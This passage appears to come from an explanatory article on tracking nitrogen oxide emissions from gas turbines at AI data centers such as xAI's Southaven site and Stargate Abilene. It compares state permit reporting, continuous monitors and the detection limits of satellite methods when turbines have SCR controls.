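A continuous emission monitoring system, which measures the pollutants in a plant's exhaust, is the most reliable source for emissions. EPA's Clean Air Markets Program Data gives hourly emissions for most large power plants, usually with their fuel use and electricity output, so there is no need to calculate megawatts from NOx.

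This database covers the TVA plant beside xAI's turbines but not the turbines. Mississippi's agreed order doesn't require xAI to monitor the temporary fleet's NOx continuously or report the fleet's output. It does require xAI to test emissions from the 14 SMT-130s, then record their temperature and pressure continuously and send the readings to the state every two weeks. Depending on where the sensors are, those readings could show when each of these turbines is running. But the SMT-130s are only 231 MW of the fleet and are its cleanest machines. The order requires no tests on the water-injected turbines, which emit nearly all of the NOx and are the reason the two satellite papers disagree.

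The permit for the permanent plant requires continuous NOx monitors, but the data may not appear in EPA's database. If the plant stays off-grid, it will be exempt from the Acid Rain Program's reporting, and its readings may go only to the state. A reader would then need to file a records request for hourly operating data and fuel use as well as NOx, because a summary of permit violations wouldn't show the plant's output.

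### Why SCR hides a plant from satellites

NOx from the permanent turbines will be much harder to detect from space. SCR removes so much of it that the SMT-130s emit about 0.04 kg per MWh, less than a tenth of the average for the other turbines. Gauld and colleagues found that their method couldn't detect the 47 kg an hour expected from the whole permanent plant, which will have about 1,240 MW of turbines.

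Qiang and colleagues estimate that their method could detect emissions of about 100 kg an hour under the conditions in Southaven that spring. At 0.04 kg per MWh, a plant with SCR would have to generate 2,500 MW to emit that much. The true threshold may be higher, because they calculated it by assuming that emissions of 216 kg an hour caused the observed rise. If the turbines emitted 870 kg an hour, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 410 kg an hour, equivalent to more than 10 GW of turbines with SCR.

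NO2 over Southaven should therefore fall sharply as xAI replaces its temporary turbines, even if the campus uses more electricity. An analyst who saw only the satellite data might think the data center had shut down.

Older sites are difficult too. At Colossus 1, Qiang and colleagues found a small rise in fall 2024, when the turbines had no SCR. But another TVA plant is only 1.7 kilometers away, and they didn't try to separate its contribution from that of the turbines.

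At Stargate Abilene, where the ten turbines have SCR, satellite measurements showed no significant change in nitrogen oxides between spring 2024 and spring 2026. Stack tests of seven of the turbines averaged about 0.02 kg per MWh. At that rate, all 360 MW at full output would emit only around 7 kg an hour, so the satellite record would look the same whether Crusoe was running all ten turbines or none.
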